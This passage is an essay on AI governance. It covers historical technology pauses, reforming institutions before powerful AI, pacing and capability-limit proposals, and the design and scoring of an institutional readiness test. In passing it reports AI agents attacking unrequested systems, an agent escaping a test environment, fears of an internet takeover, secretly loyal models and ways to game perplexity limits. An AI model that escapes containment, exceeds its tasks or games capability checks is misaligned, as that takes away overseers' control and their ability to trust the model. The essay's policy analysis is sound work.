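The Bank accepted parts of this, but in August 2004 its board broadly backed management's plan to keep investing selectively in oil, gas and mining. Wolfensohn defended the decision by pointing out that 1.6 billion people in developing countries had no electricity (IFC press release, 2004). The Bank promised to use explicit governance indicators when it decided whether to support a project, and to publish its assessment. Companies would have to disclose their revenue payments, immediately for major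 new projects and within two years for all projects.

Critics objected mainly to who would judge. Management wanted to use the Bank's existing indicators and decide case by case. Bretton Woods Project's *Bank response to oil, gas and mining review “completely inadequate”* (2004) explains that campaigners objected because these indicators did not cover problems specific to oil and mining, such as sudden changes in revenue. They wanted criteria that would show whether a country could manage those risks.

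Salim had also wanted companies to obtain the consent of the communities affected. The Bank instead offered "free, prior and informed consultation" leading to broad community support. This meant a community could not veto a project, because someone else would decide whether there was enough support. Indigenous peoples' organisations called the change unacceptable.

Both sides had a point. A strict rule could have kept electricity and income from poor people for decades because of a government they had not chosen. But a lender that makes its own case-by-case judgments has an incentive to find the next project acceptable.

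### The four cases compared

| Case | What had to be in place | Who judged | How long work waited | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | A review of the riskier experiments | A board of citizens advised and the city council decided | Seven months | Research resumed under local rules |
| Heritable gene editing | Better evidence on safety, regulatory oversight and broad societal consensus | Nobody in particular | Since 2015, apart from He's experiment | Repeated calls for a moratorium, and new consultation in South Africa |
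| Solar geoengineering | By implication, a fair and inclusive international system | Nobody in particular | Governments have not adopted the proposed ban | The campaign continues |
| Chad's oil | Legal controls on how the government spent the money | The World Bank, with a Chadian committee to check spending | The oil did not wait for the controls to prove themselves | Chad weakened the law in 2005 and the Bank withdrew in 2008 |

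Four cases are too few to show which kinds of wait usually succeed, and they differ in many ways besides their conditions. They can still help identify what could go wrong.

Cambridge had the narrowest condition, and everyone could tell when it had been met. "Broad societal consensus" is much closer to what supporters of accountable government care about, but after eleven years nobody can show whether it exists. A law that gives inspectors access to AI companies would be easy to verify, but passing it would not prove that the government answered to the public. Meeting a general condition of accountable government would prove far more, but it would be much harder to recognise.

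A condition can also be too precise. The evaluators thought the fixed spending percentages in Chad encouraged officials to spend quickly and ignore quality. The government built new facilities that could not operate because it had not budgeted for their operating costs. A similar rule for AI might require a government to spend a certain amount on oversight, and the government could comply without overseeing anything.

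Naming a judge helps only if the judge has the power to act and little to gain from a particular answer. Cambridge's council could change the law, and its members, as a group, did not work for the laboratories. The World Bank had a named role in Chad, but it was also a lender that had staked its reputation on the project. The organisers of the gene editing summit had no such stake, but they could not enforce their conditions.

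The most important lesson from Chad is that the Bank's leverage depended on timing. The Bank was strongest before it approved the project, when the companies said they could not go ahead without the Bank. Once the pipeline existed and money was coming in, it could only threaten to withhold sums that Chad no longer needed. Cambridge kept its leverage because Harvard and MIT were not going to leave, and the council could return to the subject in 1980.

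A government that wants to control AI companies should therefore get the right to inspect them before it approves their data centres and comes to depend on their taxes. The public needs protections even earlier, before the government has AI that could replace officials and soldiers. In Chad, an outside lender could at least impose conditions on the government for a while, but no equivalent lender could make the United States reform its courts.

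### How AI differs

AI is worth far more to the people building it than most of these technologies were. The research that Cambridge halted in 1976 was at universities, and the council began to worry about companies only a few years later. Heritable editing would help few patients, and solar geoengineering has no obvious customers except governments. Oil is the closest match, and its controls failed fastest. By the time Lazar and Pascal wrote, investors had put tens of billions of dollars into leading AI companies, several times the cost of the Chad pipeline. Those investors would fight a long halt much harder than Harvard fought the one in Cambridge.

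The number of developers is harder to compare. Cambridge had to deal with two universities, and the World Bank with one consortium and two governments. Far more people can edit genes, and one scientist broke the rule. AI falls between these cases. Few companies can build the most capable systems, which need enormous data centres, so inspectors could start with a short list. But anyone can download models only a few months behind the best. The leading companies also answer to rival governments, so a pause in one country could let a hostile one overtake it, which Harvard and MIT did not have to fear.

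AI is also moving much faster. Heritable editing has not become routine in eleven years of debate, so vague conditions have done limited damage. Chad had its controls on paper about four years before the oil arrived, which was too little time to make them strong. Powerful AI is perhaps a year or two away, so even the seven months that Cambridge took to study a handful of experiments would be a long wait, and would use up the average American lead over China.

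## Considering reform and AI development at the same time

If even a few months' wait is hard to get, reformers may have to work while AI advances. Some people would choose this anyway. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions have to improve together, because an obedient AI in a badly designed institution still does harm. It gives the example of a social media company that loses track of what its users want. Someone who joins to keep up with friends is counted as a "daily active user", advertisers buy that user's attention, and investors see quarterly revenue. An AI that did exactly what the company asked would keep the user scrolling. Voters and regulators could correct the company, but they might take years or decades.

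Edelman and colleagues want AI and institutions to work from a fuller record of what people care about, one that separates lasting values from addictions and fads. They accept that this is still mostly theory, with few working examples. The better arguments for reforming institutions while developing AI come from an older debate about democracy and from experiments with existing AI.

### Elections first or institutions first

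In *Electing to Fight* (2005), the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that a country should have working courts and a competent civil service before it holds mass elections. They found that states moving towards democracy with weak institutions were especially likely to go to war, partly because politicians who suddenly needed votes could win them by stirring up nationalism.

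Thomas Carothers, an expert on democracy aid, replied in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007). He agreed that early elections could go badly, especially after a war or the collapse of a state. But he doubted that anyone would build the institutions in the meantime, since independent courts could rule against the dictator who set them up. A few rulers in East Asia had built capable states before allowing free elections, but many more had promised reform and used the delay to stay in power. Carothers preferred to start opening up politics straight away, in small steps. Mansfield and Snyder answered that the order still mattered, because a badly prepared transition could end in violence and make later attempts harder.

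Carothers's doubts about rulers apply almost unchanged to AI, since the officials who would have to make government accountable would lose power by doing so. His alternative, holding elections while institutions are still being built, applies less well. Early elections can help build those institutions because even a flawed election gives people some power over their rulers. Powerful AI gives power to whoever runs it, so developing it early would help make government accountable only if people deliberately used it for that.

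### Who would reform during a moratorium?

If Congress halted the development of powerful AI until the American government was accountable, a president who strengthened the courts and regulators would be constrained by them immediately. If the reforms took four years, the AI would arrive under the next president. A president who dislikes constraints would therefore have little incentive to make the reforms.

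AI companies would badly want the halt to end, and they have money to spend on lobbying. They might lobby for independent auditors and stronger courts, but it would probably be cheaper to lobby for an easier condition for ending the halt.

If the halt on AI lasted only until government passed the accountability test, people who dislike AI would have a reason to keep government failing it. A voter who feared losing a job to AI might oppose a good civil service reform because it would bring the end of the halt closer.

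The opposition party has the best motive to strengthen checks on the executive, because they would restrain its opponents. Democrats will be in this position from January 2027, when they will control both chambers of Congress under a Republican president. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, though it would need the president's signature. Democrats may also lose their motive if they win the presidency in 2028.

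The Democrats would have the same reason to act if AI development continued, and arguably a more urgent one. A moratorium gives reformers time but doesn't give many people a new reason to reform.

There is one good reason to reform before powerful AI arrives, whether or not anyone halts its development. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. While nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, everyone has some reason to want limits on whoever does, but the winner loses that reason once the outcome is known.

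MacAskill and Moorhouse also explain why institutions could fall behind quickly. They imagine all the technological change of the past century happening in ten years, while people think and meet at their usual speed. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They want people to prepare now, partly by building AI tools that help groups make decisions, but they don't ask for a halt to AI development.

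### AI as a mediator

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is the best-known tool of this kind. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election with ranked ballots, and showed the group the winners. Members criticised the preferred statement, and the system revised it.

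Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but software can mediate thousands of groups at once. The system did not check facts, so a group that started with a false belief could agree on a statement that contained it.

Governments have since tried AI-assisted deliberation on real decisions. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 people and gathered about 450 of them online to discuss fraudulent advertisements. AI helped run the small groups and summarise what they said. In July the legislature passed a law making online platforms responsible for checking who their advertisers were. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people took part in an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a city of about 75,000. They voted more than a million times on each other's ideas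 for the area's future, and Google's AI tools sorted the results.

Both trials show that officials can now hear from many people quickly and cheaply. This can make government more responsive, but it does little to help people contest decisions or remove officials. Taiwan's ministry had asked for advice and wanted to act on it. If a government ignored its citizens' conclusions, the participants would have no more power to punish it than before. Participation in Bowling Green was voluntary, so the votes may not represent the city's residents.

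### AI as a persuader

An AI that can help people find common ground can also argue for one side. If it does so openly, critics can see its arguments and answer them. An assistant that slipped political arguments into ordinary conversations would be harder to answer, because its users might not notice.

Reformers could use persuasive AI to win support for stronger courts or a new inspector. Their opponents could use it too, and the side with more money could probably hold more AI conversations with voters. Persuasive AI therefore makes accountable government easier to achieve only if reformers can afford as much of it as their opponents and can reach the same voters.

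### Hall's case for political superintelligence

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall makes an optimistic case for "political superintelligence", by which he means tools that help citizens and officials understand problems, challenge those in power and act more effectively. He compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to obtain and helped bring about modern democracy, but only after some two centuries of upheaval. He doubts that we have that long this time.

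Hall first wants AI to make voters and officials better informed. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder where coverage was more intensive. AI might do the same for people who will never read a local paper.

He also wants everyone to have an AI delegate. It could follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its user, file comments on proposed regulations and track what representatives do between elections. This would directly help accountability. Politicians know that voters often fail to punish bad decisions because they never hear about them.

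Hall's own experiments show that much work remains. His team found that AI agents' stated values changed as they worked, and that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. In another experiment, an AI matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse its advice. Hall also asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves. They achieved almost nothing, while their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000.

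Ownership may be harder to fix than any of these problems. Companies control the models the delegates run on and can change them at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against the company that made it. He wants delegates to have something like a lawyer's duty to their users, with technical checks that would reveal a breach.

His last step is to govern the companies. Several have published principles for their models, but Hall points out that each company writes, interprets and enforces its own, and can rewrite them at any time. He suggests a constitutional convention for AI, or a conditional promise in which a company agrees that, once its competitors do the same, it will accept an outside body with the power to halt its work. He admits that companies have little incentive to give up power, and that none of the pressures on them is yet strong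 enough to make them do so.

### Are existing models enough?

Although Hall dismisses an international pause as something that "literally everyone knows will never happen", its supporters can accept nearly all of his programme, because little of it needs more powerful AI. The Habermas Machine used a language model that DeepMind had introduced in 2022. An AI delegate that reads council minutes doesn't have to outperform skilled people at most intellectual work. Researchers could use existing models to take several of the next steps Hall proposes, such as testing how AI handles political questions, getting it access to good journalism and trying out delegates where mistakes would do little harm.

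Better models might be harder to trick and keep to their instructions for longer, so a pause could still hinder reform somewhat. The effect would also depend on what the pause covered. Running a delegate for every adult would take a lot of computing power, and a ban on new data centres might make that too expensive. A ban on training more capable models would not have this effect. Citizens could also run delegates on open-weight models, which the developer cannot alter remotely once someone has downloaded them.

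AI's ability to help with reform is therefore a good argument against banning its use, but a much weaker one against delaying the next generation of models. Nobody has yet shown that any AI model has made a national government more accountable. If existing tools have hardly begun to do this, it is hard to argue that reform has to wait for better ones.

### Halts that begin when a test finds danger

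Several policies fall between waiting for reform and going ahead freely, slowing AI development only at certain points. A conditional halt, for example, lets a company continue until tests find a dangerous capability, then stops it until it has suitable safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a version that Amodei proposed in June, which would require companies to test their models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Parekh, Amodei's later proposal goes further by letting government block a training run inside a company as well as a release. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

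A conditional halt is easier to defend than a general moratorium because it delays only models that have been found dangerous or that lack safeguards. It would also make companies more accountable to government, but its effect on government's accountability to the public would depend on the procedure. If the agency had to publish its reasons and companies or citizens could challenge them in court, people would have a new way to contest decisions about AI. If the agency could keep its reasons secret, a president could block one company's model and approve another from a friend's company.

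The tests would also miss the dangers that most worry the institutions-first side. The four risks in the June proposal do not include a government using an obedient model against its own people. A model could pass every test and still be ideal for running a secret police force. Legislators could add political triggers, such as a halt on selling AI that can replace soldiers or police officers until a law specifies whose orders that AI must refuse. They could write the law before the halt begins.

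Capability tests would do less to address the gradual loss of bargaining power. That loss depends on how much work employers and ministries give to AI, which no pre-release test of a model can measure.

### Amodei's pacing plan

Pacing slows the improvement of AI so that safeguards can keep up, without waiting for a test to fail. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares studying the risks with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

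Most of his plan concerns technical safety, but he also wants to give the public more time to deliberate about how society uses AI. He does not say which decisions the public should make in that time, or how it would make them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would stop a company from using its newest model to help build the next one until a set number of days had passed. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

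Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

This gives political reformers little time. Suppose a company would normally finish three frontier models in a year, and that all progress stopped during each wait. A 14-day wait would make that year's progress take six weeks longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months. These figures are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with older models. If powerful AI were a year away, even the longest wait would give reformers less than two years, and the specific laws in the four-year reform would have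 to pass in half the time.

Some parts of the plan would nevertheless improve accountability. Evaluators inside companies could tell the public what was happening there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help voters ask better questions, but would not by themselves give anyone the power to act on the answers. Parekh writes that Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and wants people to be able to sue AI companies even if the companies have followed the regulations. Citizens could then turn to their states or the courts if the federal government failed them.

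The time would be politically useful only if legislators had specific plans for it. They would need to give the evaluators a legal right to enter companies and guarantee that Congress saw their findings. Otherwise the public would depend on the industry's voluntary promises, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) suggests that the industry perhaps should not police itself.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

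On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different way to slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after showing they had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

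In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman want common rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

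They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A language model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave the correct one a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as someone choosing between ten equally likely words.

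Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's figures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four of OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

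| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

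Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. A company might train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear incapable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. They still think the limits would do more good than harm, as long as a reasonable third party applied them.

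They also warn, as Bostrom does about a pause, that better methods could pile up unused and cause a sudden jump later, so they would prefer to limit the discovery of such methods too.

Limits of this kind would mostly gain time. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name a body through which society would decide. Its first limit depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible safety condition, but a dictatorship with good engineers could meet it without being accountable to the public.

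### Tying each step to a reform

All these policies set technical conditions for going further. Legislators could add political conditions, so that a company or government could take a particular step only after a particular reform. This would keep part of the institutions-first claim without delaying all AI until every reform is complete. The table gives some examples.

| Before anyone may | There should be |
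|---|---|
| Let AI do most of the work of building its successor | Inspectors with a legal right of entry, and public reasons for each decision to allow or stop training |
| Give AI the work of soldiers or police | A law on which orders it must refuse, and a court whose rulings it must follow |
| Let AI decide most claims for benefits | A right of appeal to an official who can understand and reverse the decision |
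| Rely on AI companies for a large share of public revenue | A fund with public accounts that no president can spend alone |

Each reform is small enough to finish in a year or two if a majority wants it, and each would limit a power before anyone has it. A country would not have to resolve every argument about its democracy first, and it would not need China's agreement, except perhaps for limits on military AI.

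This approach would still leave gaps. A government could pass all four laws and remain unresponsive on everything else. It might also evade them, for instance by classifying a police robot as equipment. And no item in the table would stop companies from replacing most workers, so people might keep their formal rights but lose the bargaining power that helps protect those rights.

### What happens when AI starts to pay

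The main weakness of reforming institutions while developing AI is that people may lose interest in reform once they benefit from the technology. Chad weakened the controls on its oil money about two years after the oil began to flow. Powerful AI could bring in far more money and reach many more people. Investors would want faster releases, governments would want the tax revenue, and voters who had just received a cure or a payment might not care much about oversight.

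There are already signs of this pressure. The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 partly to investors' demands, and the company had gone public earlier in November. If a company whose chief executive publicly argues for slowing down struggles to follow his advice, others will probably struggle more. However, Anthropic did delay its next model, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training at what it called "a real competitive cost".

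Public pressure for limits on AI has so far grown along with the industry. AI companies earned more in 2026 than ever before, yet voters supported restrictions on data centres, and so did politicians in both parties. That may be because most people have had higher electricity bills and worried about jobs without sharing in the profits. If so, the pressure would be most likely to fade when AI began to benefit ordinary voters, and it might return only after a disaster.

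Reformers could reduce the danger by putting a time limit on permission for frontier training. A law might allow training for two years at a time, after which it would have to stop unless the promised reforms were in force and Congress voted to renew the permission. Inaction would then favour the reformers, rather than the researchers as it did in Cambridge.

An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to demand more, but they may not take it. In 2008, Congress gave the government broad powers to collect foreigners' communications, with an expiry date so that Congress would have to reconsider them. It renewed the powers in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite repeated complaints that officials were searching the data for Americans' communications without a warrant.

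## Writing and scoring a test of institutional readiness

A readiness test is a set of measures and a pass mark for judging whether a country's institutions can govern powerful AI in the public interest. Legislators would find it harder to renew a permission out of habit if they had to apply the test first. Whoever writes the test should publish the measures and the pass mark before any country takes it, because a government that could choose the pass mark afterwards would probably choose one it had already reached.

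### Accountability and capacity

A government can answer to its public and still be unable to govern AI. Denmark has the highest V-Dem score in the world, but its ministers could not stop a company in California from training a model. A government can also have power over large companies without answering to its public. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a large payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Voters could not have removed those regulators if they had misused their power.

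A country should have to pass two separate parts of the test. One covers general accountability: authorisation, responsiveness, contestation and removal. The other covers five capacities for governing AI. If the two scores were added together, strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. The test might then pass a state that had great power over AI but little accountability to its people, which is the outcome that supporters of waiting most want to avoid.

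| Capacity | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Legal power to stop a developer | Whether an official can halt a training run or a release within days under existing law |
| Technical staff | Whether the regulator's own engineers can repeat a company's safety tests and find a fault that someone has planted in a model |
| Access to company systems | Whether inspectors can arrive without notice and test models that the company uses only in-house |
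| Courts that can review state uses of AI | Whether people can find out that an agency used AI on them, afford to sue and get a judge to stop it |
| Protection against capture | Whether officials can publish a finding that the industry or the president dislikes and keep their jobs |

### What the Democracy Levels measure

No existing index covers all of this, so a tester would have to borrow from several. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, which uses six levels to describe how much of a decision an authority has handed over to the public. The framework is designed for AI companies, regulators and AI systems.

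| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a full decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a decision that the authority cannot veto |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically in certain circumstances, such as before a company deploys a new model |
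| L5 | Also determines when and how such processes take place, within a system of checks and balances |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but its opinions on Meta's general policies are only L1. Taiwan's consultation on fraudulent advertisements would also be L1, since the ministry asked for advice and could have ignored it.

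A higher level is not always better. If the participants are badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, binding an authority to their decision could do harm. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a checklist of questions about such qualities, which evaluators answer in words rather than numbers. The Oversight Board does badly on representativeness, because Meta did not design it to represent the public.

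The framework does not score countries and, by design, does not specify which decisions the public should make. In a readiness test, it would be most useful for judging whether citizens' answer would bind anyone if their government asked them whether to allow the next generation of models. A tester could require at least L3 for that decision, but would still need other evidence about inspectors and courts.

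### What the Global Index on Responsible AI measures

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries from 0 to 100. Local researchers looked for laws, policies and strategies on 17 subjects, including children's rights, safety and how governments buy AI, and for evidence that governments had acted on them. Their findings make up 60% of the score. Another 30% comes from other organisations' data on background conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and 10% from the work of civil society groups.

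The average score was about 35. Norway came first with 75, while the United Kingdom scored 67, the United States 53 and China 44. Almost every government has made some commitment to responsible AI, but the researchers found evidence of action in only 55% of cases where a policy existed. The action was often a training course or workshop, which 70 countries had organised. Only 28 of the 135 countries had an independent oversight body, and only 18% required their governments to disclose the AI systems they use.

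These results are useful to a tester, but a good score does not mean that a country's institutions are accountable to the public. On AI policy alone, China scored 50.9, almost the same as the United States (51.1) and higher than Switzerland (46.9). China has written many rules about AI, but its people cannot remove the officials who wrote them.

The index penalizes governments that use AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, such as mass biometric surveillance. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of such uses in 35 countries. They multiply a country's score by 0.96 if they find one category of misuse and by 0.90 if they find four or more, so misuse can lower a country's score by at most a tenth.

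The published figures imply that China and the Netherlands both received the full penalty. Without it, the Netherlands would have come first with 77 instead of fifth with 70. It is hard to believe that the Dutch government misuses AI as badly as the Chinese one. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may suffer from detection bias, because researchers can find more evidence there.

Adams and colleagues' index also leaves out the conduct of AI companies, and its evidence stops at September 2025. It covers 135 countries but not Denmark, which ranks first in the World Justice Project's 2026 rule-of-law ranking, according to Säfvelin's *Auktoritarism är inte längre en trend* (2026).

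Capture may be the hardest item to measure. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* ranks 182 countries by how corrupt their public sectors appear to be. But critics of AI companies worry mostly about legal influence, such as donations, lobbying and the prospect of a well-paid job. A regulator's staff who never take a bribe might still go easy on a company they hope to join.

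### Readiness to adopt AI

Several indices have "AI readiness" in their names, and a legislature short of time might use one. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes a yearly Government AI Readiness Index. Nextgov's *U.S. Tops Government AI Readiness Index* (2022) reports that the United States ranked first in the 2021 edition because of its mature technology sector. The indicators included software spending and industry investment in new technology. *Data Critique* reports that the 2024 edition assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and that the final score was a simple average.

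The 2025 edition is somewhat closer to what a readiness test needs. ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* explains that the question is now how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* lists the capacity to govern AI, along with data and skills, among the main differences between countries.

Being able to use AI well is different from having to answer for its use. An unaccountable government with good data and skilled staff could automate its police sooner than a disorganised one. For that government, a high score for readiness to adopt AI would be a reason to wait longer.

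### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a country scores 0.9 for its courts, 0.8 for the legal power to stop a developer, 0.8 for technical staff, 0.7 for protection against capture and 0.3 for access to company systems. Its average is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.70

With a pass mark of 0.65, the country passes. Under a weakest-link rule, only the lowest score counts, so the country gets 0.3 and fails.

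The weakest-link rule suits this danger better because the five capacities depend on each other, and because people who want to seize power will look for the weakest institution to go through. A regulator with excellent engineers and every legal power it needs still cannot stop a dangerous model it has never been allowed to see. A company with a secretly loyal model would not have to defeat the courts, because it could keep inspectors out.

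The scoring rule also affects how governments try to improve. If the test averages its scores, a government can raise its result by hiring more engineers, even while companies stay closed to inspectors. A government judged by its lowest score has to get inspectors access first.

An average can hide a serious weakness in real data too. World Justice Project (2025) ranked the United States 27th of 143 countries for the rule of law overall. But National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025) notes that it ranked 112th for whether people can access and afford the civil courts. Someone who wrongly lost their benefits because of an algorithm could therefore struggle to challenge the decision in court, despite the country's much higher overall rank.

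A possible compromise is the geometric mean, which falls faster than an ordinary average when one score is low. For five scores, it is the fifth root of their product:

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.655

The country would still just pass, although its inspectors could see very little of what companies were building.

The drawback of the weakest-link rule is that a country has five chances to fail because of measurement error. Suppose its true score is 0.70 on every capacity, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, which is the typical size of a random error. Each capacity then has an 84% chance of scoring above 0.65, but the chance that all five do is about 42%.

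The weakest-link rule can also be too strict when one resource can substitute for another. For example, a regulator with few engineers of its own might borrow some from a university. It therefore makes sense to average different measures of the same capacity, which also helps cancel out random errors, and to apply the rule only between capacities.

### How often an unready country would pass

Random errors can also let a country pass when it should fail. Suppose its weakest capacity has a true score of 0.60, the others are far above the pass mark of 0.65, and the standard error is again 0.05. The pass mark is then one standard error above the weakest capacity's true score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the country will wrongly pass about 16% of the time.

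A country that fails can try again next year. If each year's error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful pass in five yearly tests is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

An unready country could thus have a better than even chance of passing without improving at all, just by taking the test every year.

Requiring two passes in a row makes this much less likely. The chance of wrongly passing in two given years is 0.16², or about 2.5%. Five years contain four such pairs, and the chance that the country wrongly passes both years of at least one pair is about 9%.

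Raising the pass mark to 0.70 would have a similar effect. The table compares these rules for two countries whose true scores on their weakest capacity are 0.60 and 0.70.

| Rule | 0.60 country passes at the first opportunity | 0.60 country passes within five years | 0.70 country passes at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass at 0.65 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| Two passes in a row at 0.65 | 2.5% | 9% | 71% |
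| One pass at 0.70 | 2.3% | 11% | 50% |

Requiring two passes in a row is less harsh on the country that deserves 0.70 than raising the pass mark, but that country would still need 2.6 yearly tests on average, compared with 1.2 if one pass were enough. The extra wait of more than a year would add little safety, because its institutions were good enough from the start.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because the same experts may rate a country every year using the same questions. If they made the same error each time, a country that passed once would pass again, so requiring two passes would leave its chance of passing at 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two years' errors, the chance would be about 6%.

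It would be better for two teams to test the country in the same year using different evidence. For example, one could use expert ratings and the other inspections. The teams would be less likely to make the same mistakes, and a ready country would not have to wait for another year's results.

### Gaming the score

Once a score determines whether a country may build powerful AI, governments and companies will try to raise it without changing anything important. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* would be fairly easy to game because it counts government initiatives. A ministry could gain points by holding more workshops. It could also publish non-binding policies, which already make up 164 of the 215 recent AI policies and similar documents in the index.

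Testers can make the test harder to game by relying on people the government does not control. World Justice Project (2025) based its index on the experiences of more than 215,000 ordinary people and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars. A government cannot easily coach that many people, though it may frighten them. Testers could also pick at random which court cases and inspections to examine, so that officials could not prepare a few good examples in advance.

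The Dutch result also suggests that a government can protect its country's score by hiding evidence of AI misuse if the country loses points only when someone discovers the misuse. A country should therefore lose at least as many points when its government refuses to disclose as it would for the worst misuse that disclosure could reveal.

### Backsliding after a pass

A country can also pass the test honestly and then get worse. Hungary joined the European Union in 2004, after meeting its requirement for stable democratic institutions and the rule of law. By 2025 it ranked 79th of 143 countries for the rule of law, with one of the three lowest scores in a region that covers the EU, its close partners and North America, according to Romania Insider's *Romania ranks lower in this year’s WJP Rule of Law Index* (2025). The EU could have refused to admit Hungary, but it had much less power over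 the country once Hungary was a member.

A pass should therefore expire unless the country continues to meet the test's requirements. Annual scores may be too slow, since the American V-Dem score fell by 0.18 in one year. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) is quarterly, so faster monitoring is possible. Certain events could also suspend a pass immediately, such as a government defying its highest court, postponing an election or dismissing the inspectors.

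The score needed to keep a pass should be a little lower than the score needed to earn it. If both were 0.65, a country that deserved 0.70 would have a 16% chance each year of wrongly losing its pass, and its developers would keep stopping and starting. If it lost the pass only below 0.60, the chance would be about 2%.

Taking away a country's pass could stop it from training better models or giving police work to AI, but the country would still have the models it had already built.

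### Standards that nobody meets

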